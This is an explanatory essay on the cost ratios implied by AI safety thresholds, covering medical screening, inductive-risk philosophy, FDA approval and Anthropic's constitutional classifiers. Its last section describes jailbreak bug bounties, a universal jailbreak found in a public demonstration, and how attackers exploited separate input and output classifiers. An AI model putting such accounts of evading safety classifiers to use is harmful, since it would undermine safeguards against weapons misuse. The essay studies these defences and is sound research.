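# Who sets the balance between false alarms and misses in AI safety thresholds

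## False alarms, misses and the cost ratio a threshold implies

An AI safety threshold is the point at which a score, a test result or a legal condition triggers a safeguard, a restriction or a report. A chatbot company may block every request that a screening model scores above 0.5. A developer may promise tighter security for any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A legislature may require companies to report incidents above some level of harm. The people who set these thresholds work from uncertain evidence, so some cases will fall on the wrong side.

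A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a system, test or rule treats something harmless as dangerous. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it treats something dangerous as safe. "Positive" always means "treated as dangerous", so a model that passes its safety tests has tested negative. The form each error takes depends on the kind of threshold.

| Threshold | A positive | A false alarm | A miss |
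|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | The filter blocks or reroutes a request | A student's harmless chemistry question goes unanswered | A weapon-maker gets a full answer |
| Capability threshold | The developer treats a model as dangerous | Heavy safeguards burden a model that lacks the dangerous ability | A model that has the ability ships without them |
| Decision to stop a model | The developer or a government delays, withdraws or switches off a model | Users lose a safe model for no reason | An unsafe model goes out or keeps running |
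| Report of a user or incident | A company notifies the police or a regulator | Police question someone who meant no harm, or a regulator reads about a trivial fault | A real threat or serious failure stays inside the company |

A request filter of this kind, called a refusal classifier, is a model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it scores as dangerous. A fallback is rerouting to a less capable model, which answers in place of the stronger one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back. A referral is a report about a user that a company makes to the authorities on its own initiative.

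*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, advises developers to adjust a filter's threshold until it balances over-filtering and safety. To follow that advice, a developer needs to know how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

### The decision rule

Call that number R, the cost ratio: the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, so that a miss costs R, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Now take a single case with probability p of being dangerous. Acting against it is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × R. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

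p > 1/(1 + R).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right policy is to block, delay or report whenever the chance of danger exceeds a threshold of 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle for machine learning, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities.

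The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a cost ratio from a threshold. Someone who acts only when the probability is at least t behaves as if R = (1 − t)/t. This implied ratio is the cost ratio that would make t the best threshold. Medical statisticians use the calculation routinely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a 5% threshold for treatment implies a ratio of 19. Some researchers print the conversion next to their results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, considers thresholds from 5% to 30% and notes that a missed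 malignancy then weighs between about 19 and 2.33 times as much as a needless referral to an expert.

Converting an AI filter's threshold into a cost ratio is easy to get wrong, because a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes a detector of unsafe requests for models that read both images and text. Its developers set the threshold at 0.4 to favour fewer false refusals, and stated no cost ratio. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives 1.5, but that ratio is valid only if about 40% of the requests that score 0.4 in deployment are unsafe.

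The assumption that correct decisions do no harm also needs relaxing. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) instead divide how much worse a miss is than a catch by how much worse a false alarm is than correctly leaving a case alone. Their medical example is a disease with no effective treatment, where a missed diagnosis makes little difference, however severe the disease. Similarly, if a user blocked by a filter can find the same instructions in a library, the catch has prevented little harm and R is small.

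Kaivanto and Steel treat the implied ratio, R, as a reconstruction of the values that would justify a threshold, which may differ from the values that led to it. People also pick thresholds out of habit or convenience. The calculation still shows how the threshold weighs false alarms against misses. No test result can supply R, because it compares one kind of harm with another.

### The detection curve

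An operator seldom has a trustworthy probability for each case. It usually has a score and labelled examples that show how the score behaves. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with eye pressure as a test for glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the diseased eyes but also flags more of the healthy ones.

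The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate, the share of dangerous cases that the test flags, on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, on the horizontal axis. Each point on the curve is a possible cut-off. A cut-off so high that no case reaches it is at the bottom left, and one so low that every case reaches it is at the top right. Between them, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the curve to post-war work on radar signals, from which it spread to psychology and then to radiology.

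A better test has a higher ROC curve, while changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the same curve. So when a company announces fewer false alarms, it may have built a better filter or accepted more misses, and readers can't tell which from the false-alarm figure alone.

The best point on the curve depends on R and on the base rate, b, which is the share of all cases that really are dangerous. Suppose an operator lowers the cut-off a little, so that the false-alarm rate rises by a small amount dF and the detection rate by dD. Harmless cases make up 1 − b of the total, so the change adds (1 − b) × dF false alarms per case, at a cost of 1 each. It adds b × dD catches, each of which saves R. Lowering the cut-off pays until the two amounts are equal, and at that point the slope of the curve is

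dD/dF = ((1 − b)/b) × (1/R).

The curve is steep at the bottom left, where the test flags very little. The best threshold therefore flags fewer cases when the danger is rarer and more when the cost ratio is higher. This is equivalent to the rule for single cases, because at the best point on the curve, a case that just reaches the cut-off has a probability of danger of 1/(1 + R).

The best cut-off can depend heavily on the base rate. In the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, a missed cancer counts as half a year of life lost and a false alarm as a twentieth of a year, so the cost ratio R is 10. Where 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best cut-off catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 17% of healthy people. Where only 1% have it, the best cut-off for the same test and the same cost ratio catches 42% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy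 people.

Kaivanto and Steel run a similar exercise for tuberculosis, using a cost ratio of 400 from a 1971 American estimate. The best false-alarm rate for their model test is 1.6% at a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, but 78% at 87 in 10,000, the prevalence in one province of Zambia. They conclude that a very small base rate can outweigh any plausible change in the costs. This is a problem for AI misuse, where dangerous cases are rare and those that go unnoticed are never counted.

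### A million requests, ten of them dangerous

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million requests, ten of which are dangerous. Its operator can set the filter's cut-off high, which blocks few requests, or low, which blocks more.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off | Change from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 6 | 9 | 3 more |
| Misses | 4 | 1 | 3 fewer |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 more |
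| False alarms per catch | 167 | 1,111 | 3,000 |

The operator's choice of the low cut-off makes sense only if a miss is at least 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The high cut-off would have made six of the nine catches with 1,000 false alarms. The low cut-off adds three catches and 9,000 false alarms, or 3,000 false alarms for each extra catch. The average over all nine catches is only 1,111 false alarms each, but it understates the implied ratio because it includes the six catches that the high cut-off would also have made.

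Suppose the operator judges one miss to be as bad as 2,000 false alarms. With no filter, the ten misses would cost 20,000 units. The low cut-off would cost 12,000 (10,000 false alarms plus one miss), and the high cut-off would cost 9,000 (1,000 false alarms plus four misses). Comparing 2,000 with the average of 1,111 shows only that the low cut-off is better than no filter. An operator who relied on that comparison would have kept the low cut-off, which blocks too much.

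The decision rule gives the same answer. Three of the 9,003 requests between the two cut-offs are dangerous, so a request in that band has a 1 in 3,001 chance of being dangerous. Setting 1/(1 + R) equal to 1/3,001 gives R = 3,000.

Comparing two settings gives only a lower bound on the ratio, R, and an upper bound requires a third setting. If a still lower cut-off would catch the tenth dangerous request but add 90,000 false alarms, an operator who rejects it is behaving as if R lies somewhere between 3,000 and 90,000. That range is wide, and probably about as much as an outsider could learn. It also depends on the assumption that ten of the million requests are dangerous. If a hundred were dangerous and the filter's two rates stayed the same, moving to the low cut-off would catch thirty more of them with roughly the same 9,000 extra false alarms, and the lower bound would drop to 300.

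Published rates need the same conversion. In an example from Swets and colleagues, lowering the threshold for reading mammograms lets readers find 15 more of every 100 cancers present, but they also wrongly flag 30 more of every 100 women without cancer. These rates apply to different groups of women, so the number of extra false alarms per extra cancer found depends on how common cancer is. If one woman in twenty has cancer, 10,000 screenings yield 75 more cancers found and 2,850 more false alarms. That is 38 false alarms per extra cancer found, rather than the 2 obtained by dividing 30 by 15.

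### The denominator

The 10,000 false alarms at the low cut-off are 1% of all harmless requests but 99.9% of everything the filter blocked. If the million requests came from 50,000 users in 200,000 sessions, and the filter blocked nobody twice, the false alarms affected 5% of sessions and 20% of users. If all of them fell on biologists, who sent 20,000 of the requests, the filter blocked half of what biologists asked. All these figures are correct, so a company could choose which one to report depending on whether it wanted to look careful or permissive.

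Published figures also use different denominators. When the AI developer Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, reported that a filter for an earlier model flagged 0.05% of queries. While developing it, they had set cut-offs so that classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The session and query figures can't be compared directly, because one session can hold many queries and the two sets of safeguards cover different topics. Neither is strictly a false-alarm rate, because both include any dangerous requests that the filters rightly caught.

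An average error rate over all traffic can also hide which users bear most of the errors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a much harder one. Someone who asks professional-level chemistry questions would be wrongly flagged far more often than the average user.

Detection rates have the same weakness, since they depend on which dangerous cases the test includes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of one filter and found that this affected the share of harmful prompts getting through differently on two standard test sets. Testing on the easier set alone could make the filter look less sensitive to its threshold than it is.

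Measured detection rates also depend on how evaluators count refusals. In *BioFirewall* (2026), language models screened biological sequences for hazards, and some models refused. Claude Opus 4.8 refused on 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Counting refusals as detections, instead of excluding them from the total, changed the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten.

### Capping one error

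Many operators never estimate R. They set a maximum rate for one kind of error and then minimize the other. Swets and colleagues describe this as a reasonable goal when someone can say that a certain false-alarm rate is acceptable and any higher rate is intolerable.

Capping the false alarm rate suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared filters for reviewing logged conversations by letting each one flag at most 5% of safe items. Under that cap, their own filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 46.6%. The two had nearly tied on F1 (88.8% against 88.5%), a common score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. A buyer with limited reviewers would learn more from the capped comparison than from F1.

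The cap still implies a cost ratio. It fixes a point on the detection curve, and the curve's slope at that point, together with the base rate, determines the ratio. Kaivanto and Steel make this argument about the 5% significance level, which many sciences use by convention as a cap on false positives. For a fairly accurate test in their model, the slope at that point is 3.63. If harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by 10 to 1, the cap implies that a miss is about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If ten cases in a million are dangerous, the same cap on the same test implies a ratio of about 27,500. An operator who keeps the cap while the base rate changes is changing the implied ratio, probably without noticing.

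Capping misses instead is appealing where a single miss could be a catastrophe. Some rules for dangerous capabilities lean this way, requiring stronger safeguards unless tests can rule the danger out. But false alarms then have no limit, and the last few catches tend to add the most of them, like the tenth dangerous request in the example above. Showing that misses are rare also takes many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how the number of clean test runs needed before a release grows with the cost ratio.

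### Three questions for any threshold

False alarms and misses usually harm different people. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical threshold reflects the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system, and the answer can change where the threshold should be set. A chatbot company gets complaints and loses customers over false alarms, while most of the harm from a miss may fall on strangers.

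Whoever sets a threshold might justify it with an explicit cost ratio, a review budget, a legal duty, or just a description of how bad a miss would be. Anthropic gave such a description in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), explaining that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That is a reason for a high cost ratio, but it doesn't establish whether the ratio should be 1,000 or 1,000,000.

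To work out the cost ratio a threshold implies, an outsider needs whoever set it to disclose the base rate and the false alarm and miss rates, with their denominators, at that threshold and at its nearest alternatives.

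## Why evidence alone cannot fix the ratio

No test result can determine how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so setting a threshold requires a value judgement. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists can leave that judgement to others. The same question applies to anyone who reports an AI safety test result.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

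Many philosophers in the early 1950s accepted that values influence which problems scientists study, but thought they had no place in testing a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued against them in four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
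3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

In Rudner's examples from factory quality control, someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

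Richard Jeffrey attacked the first step in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept them. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe gets one of the two decisions wrong, and always applying the stricter standard would wrongly withhold the vaccine from the monkey. Jeffrey's solution was for the scientist to report the probability, which is p in the decision rule, and for the doctor and the vet each to set R by weighing the harms of each kind of error.

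Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. He also admitted that real science looks quite different, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

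Later philosophers gave new versions of the counter-reply. Koray Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, cites Daniel Steel's argument that a probability depends on data, background knowledge and a statistical model, which someone must accept first. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), looks at how advisers communicate their results. For example, a laboratory that has to label a risk "low", "medium" or "high" must round a borderline probability up or down, and so risks either overstating or understating the danger.

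Isaac Levi defended value-free science while agreeing that scientists accept hypotheses. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and later work, he held that the standards of scientific inference settle how much evidence scientists need. The mistakes that count are failures in the search for truth, and practical harms are a matter for whoever acts on the result. This seems reasonable for research with no immediate use, but for a safety threshold it only moves the value judgment to the release decision. A developer could accept as a scientific finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability and still have to decide whether the finding is certain enough to release the model.

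Gregor Betz proposed a different defence, in which scientists hedge their findings until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. A laboratory might report that a model's chance of having the ability is between 2% and 30%. That statement may well be free of value judgements, but if the threshold is 10%, the developer can't decide what to do from it alone.

### Borderline rat livers

Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also take such risks earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

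Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have read the same slides of the female rats' livers three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and their tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading couldn't agree, even with a new classification system meant to make things clearer, so they decided by majority vote.

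A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss more cancers, making dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous than it is. Hiding which rats had received dioxin might have spread these errors evenly between the groups, but the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so a pathologist could still tell which rats had received them. The readings also affected regulation, as when Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

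The scientists then had to decide whether very low doses were harmless. The study used about 50 rats per dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a harmless dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none does, such as the United States.

Douglas answers Jeffrey that public decision-makers never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the risks themselves. Douglas gives values a role only where there is a real chance of error with foreseeable consequences, and wanting dioxin to be safe is still no evidence that it is. Philosophers also disagree about how much the hidden choices matter. Karaca notes that when Eric Winsberg made a similar argument about climate models, Wendy Parker replied that it exaggerated the influence of social values on the estimates.

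### Jeffrey's reply applied to a safety test

Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI model can help amateurs carry out a dangerous biological procedure. It follows Jeffrey's advice and publishes a score and a probability, but no verdict. This is feasible and useful, because a company planning a public release and a hospital giving access to twenty vetted researchers could apply different thresholds to the same figures, like the doctor and the vet.

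But the laboratory would already have made many choices. Say its experts grade 200 of the model's answers and find 20 clearly usable, 150 clearly useless and 30 borderline. The model scores 10% if the borderline answers fail and 25% if they pass. If a regulator's threshold is 15%, the graders decide whether the model crosses it by how they treat the borderline answers, perhaps without knowing that the threshold exists.

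The laboratory also chose the tasks, the number of attempts and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance. It decided whether to count a refusal as inability, and a similar choice changed a measured detection rate tenfold in *BioFirewall*. Finally, it had to use a score on written answers to estimate the probability that a real amateur would succeed, which is probably the step with the least data.

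The laboratory could publish both the 10% and the 25%, which would deal with the borderline answers. But ten choices with two options each produce up to 1,024 different scores, and somebody has to decide which of them go in the summary. A practical version of Jeffrey's proposal would be to publish the results under the few choices that change the score most and state which error each option makes more likely.

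Jeffrey's example also relies on the doctor and the vet being able to act separately. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the decision is the same for everybody, so only one threshold can apply, even when people reading the same probability have different cost ratios.

### Error costs in machine learning

Modellers make some of the choices before a model has any score to report. Karaca examines models that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. Training one means minimizing a total penalty for errors, so the modeller needs a penalty for each kind of error. Modellers can't get these penalties from the data, and Karaca concludes that they have to make social value judgements to set them.

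Karaca separates these judgements from those of the people who later decide whether to use the model. One filter could therefore contain two cost ratios. Its developer might penalize a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm in training, and a customer might then choose a cut-off believing that the scores are plain probabilities. A customer who knew to recalibrate the scores against real cases could remove some of the distortion.

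Justin Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues similarly that designing software to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes involves trade-offs that reflect values. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, rejects a machine-learning version of Jeffrey's position, which holds that values enter only through the data and the decisions people make with the output. Tom Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some of these arguments hasty. Many models can fit the same data, but a designer may have good reasons to prefer one based on accuracy rather than ethics. Sterkenburg still agrees that putting those reasons into practice involves other value judgements, so the dispute is mostly about how far values reach into the algorithm. The case is easier to make for thresholds that trigger an action, which *Fairness in machine learning* (2020)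 calls value-laden because they trade false positives against false negatives.

Conclusions from test scores carry inductive risk even when no threshold is attached. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective. The opposite error could harm the people a policy is meant to help and waste public money.

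A study can state its ratio openly, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does for donated kidneys. Its model estimates whether a kidney should stay in the normal order of offers to patients or go outside it. The penalty is 1 unit for wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order and β for wrongly taking it out. The study fixed seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9. Its main results use 0.5, so a kidney stays in the normal order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. A reader who prefers another ratio can see how the policy would perform under it.

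### A worked precedent: drug approval

By convention, a trial submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) trace such conventions to manufacturing and calculate the error rates that would do patients the least expected harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a revised version under the same title.

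A positive here means keeping a drug off the market. A false alarm rejects a drug that works, and a miss approves one that doesn't work and has side effects. (Trial statisticians use "false positive" the other way round, for approving a useless drug.)

Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm of a false alarm, which is rejecting a good drug, by the severity of the disease the drug would treat. They added the disease's deaths to the years its patients live with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divided the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For the harm of a miss, which is approving a useless drug, they did the same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment and got 0.07. The ratio for pancreatic cancer is therefore 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, so approving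 a useless drug is about a tenth as bad as rejecting a good one.

They then assumed each drug had an even chance of working and looked for the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected harm, including harm to trial participants and from delay. The table shows some of their 2015 results, with harm ratios calculated from the published severities.

| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio R | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
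|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.1 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.6 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version, the best rate is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues conclude that the 2.5% standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

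The prostate result is easy to misread as a verdict on the cost ratio. Let d be the average gap between the trial results of a working drug and a useless one, measured in standard errors. With even odds that the drug works, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula puts the best cut-off at

d/2 + (ln R)/d.

A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug has a d of 3.24 and a cut-off of 1.96, which implies an R of about 3 (about 4 if the chance is 85%, and about 1.8 if it is 95%). A miss thus already counts for more under the convention than under the R of 1.4 calculated for prostate cancer. The recommended error rate is stricter only because the recommended trial is larger, with 2,414 patients in each group instead of 1,345, and a larger trial can reduce both errors. At the conventional size, an R of 1.4 would imply an error rate of about 4%, looser than the FDA's.

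The results also depend on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. If the chance is 60% instead of 50%, the best rate for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The severities involve value judgements too, since someone had to decide that mild anaemia scores 0.005 on the disability scale and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. Montazerhodjat and Lo call the method objective, but "open" might be a better word, because a critic can change any of the weights and rerun the calculation.

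In practice the FDA is more flexible than its standard. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency adjusts the acceptable risk of failure to patients' needs, apparently case by case, which helps seriously ill people but makes its decisions hard to explain.

### Who is entitled to choose

The case for letting developers set the ratio is mainly practical. They know their systems, see how people use them and can change a threshold within hours. If Karaca is right, they will also make some of the value judgements no matter who has formal authority. But since strangers bear much of the harm from misses, the ratio that suits a company is likely to be too low for the public. Jessica Eaglin, in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, adds an objection about legitimacy. Developers of the crime-prediction tools that courts use in sentencing make judgements about equality and the purpose of punishment without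 law to govern them.

Technical experts can estimate error rates better than anyone else, and independent experts have less money at stake. But a toxicologist can know how likely dioxin is to cause cancer without knowing how much industry should pay to prevent one case. Experts may also weigh harms badly, even when weighing them is their job. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that behavioural biases distort how the FDA balances risks and benefits.

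The people who bear the errors have a moral claim that the other groups lack. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest a board of patient representatives to estimate the harm of each error. This works fairly well in medicine because the same patient could die for lack of a good drug or suffer from a bad one. With AI, the biologist whose question a filter blocks and the victims of a biological weapon are usually different people, and nobody can identify the victims in advance to include them on a board. Each side would also have reason to push for an extreme ratio that harms the other. *Fairness in machine learning* describes a similar conflict over releasing defendants before trial, where misses put other people at risk and how much weight to give each side's claims is a substantive moral question.

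Elected bodies probably have the best claim to settle a conflict like that, since they answer to both groups and can impose a risk on people who haven't individually agreed to it. But a legislature that wrote one number into law could repeat the problem of the 2.5% standard, and the right threshold for an AI filter can change whenever the base rate does. If the legislature stated only a principle, someone else would have to choose the number. In 2012 the US Congress recognized the value of patients' input to FDA decisions, but turning that input into weights for the two kinds of error was still only a proposal three years later, when Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested their board. They would have the board advise and leave approval to FDA officials alone, so that no one group could manipulate the numbers.

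## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Constitutional classifiers are refusal classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's training leads it to decline many such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers are separate checks on what users ask and what Claude answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later. Both papers give refusal rates, attack results and the method for choosing the cut-off, so they are good sources for trying to work out an implied ratio.

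### From written rules to a score

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the chemicals that an international treaty controls most tightly. It allows school laboratory procedures, the chemistry of cooking and very basic information about chemical weapons.

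A language model with no training to refuse then writes many questions and answers for each category of rule. The researchers add versions of these that are translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, along with harmless queries from contractors. They train the classifiers on this labelled collection. In the 2025 version, one classifier reads the user's input. Another scores Claude's answer as it appears, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes the cut-off, the system stops the answer, though the user may already have read part of it.

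The rules also determine some of what counts as an error. Under its instructions, the input classifier must flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher, whatever the cipher contains, and any text too garbled to understand. If a teenager teaches Claude a secret code invented for fun, flagging it is correct under those rules, though most people would call it a false alarm. Douglas found the same kind of early choice in the rat liver study.

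Sharma and colleagues also found that training data made from rules defining what is harmless improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because it helped the classifiers better distinguish ordinary questions from dangerous ones.

### The 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to find flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized robustness when setting its cut-offs, and they called the resulting refusal rate impractically high.

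Anthropic then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The fall from 44% to 0.38 points is partly due to the narrower subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, still far below 44%.

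To choose the cut-offs, they tried many combinations for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% refusals on single WildChat questions
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious

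So this was a cap on false alarms, with the misses left to fall wherever the classifiers' quality put them.

A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 showed that an average miss rate can reveal little about the worst case. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four people had cleared all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an automated grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Even so, an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it, and a 4.4% success rate across 10,000 assorted prompts doesn't measure that risk.

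### Nineteen conversations

The 0.38-point rise comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations by free and paying users of Claude.ai, so it amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic called the rise "not statistically significant" in its announcement.

In the usual sense, that means a gap this large could easily occur by chance even if the classifiers caused no extra refusals. It doesn't mean that they caused none. A symmetrical 95% confidence interval around 0.38 percentage points that reaches down to zero must also reach up to at least 0.76. The data would then be compatible with anything from no extra refusals to twice the reported number, or 7,600 per million conversations.

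The test may also have been the wrong one. Classifiers placed around a model can add refusals but can't remove any. If the researchers ran the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, as their description suggests, then the 19 extra refusals are a direct count of what the classifiers did. A standard calculation would put the true rate between about 0.23% and 0.59%, which excludes zero. The published error bars treat the two refusal rates as separate proportions, so the 19 get lost among the refusals that Claude makes anyway. (If Claude wrote fresh answers for each run, some of the 19 could still be chance.)

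Sharma and colleagues directly counted the refusals that the classifiers added in 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals for general traffic. They describe this burden as relatively moderate and expect it to shrink as classifiers improve.

### A first stage that can afford false alarms

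The 2025 design used one classifier for questions and another for answers, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. They replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. The new classifier was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing.

To reduce computation, Anthropic's final system screens traffic in two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers Claude produces internally while writing an answer. Claude produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger, separate classifier. The system refuses only if a weighted average of the two scores passes the final cut-off.

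The researchers ran this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the whole system ultimately flagged 0.05%. If every flag from the probe had led to a refusal, the system would have refused about one query in 18.

The harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm differs greatly between the two cut-offs. A false alarm by the probe uses a little extra computing, and the user probably never notices. A miss by the probe is usually final, because the larger classifier never sees the exchange. The ratio for the probe is therefore enormous, and the decision rule favours a very low cut-off. A false alarm at the final decision denies somebody an answer, so the ratio there is smaller and the cut-off should be higher. An earlier version with two classifiers in sequence followed the same logic. Cunningham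 and colleagues set its screening cut-off to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which limits misses, and its final cut-off to flag 0.1% of WildChat, which limits false alarms.

The comparison covers four designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 one. A "serious vulnerability" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

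| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
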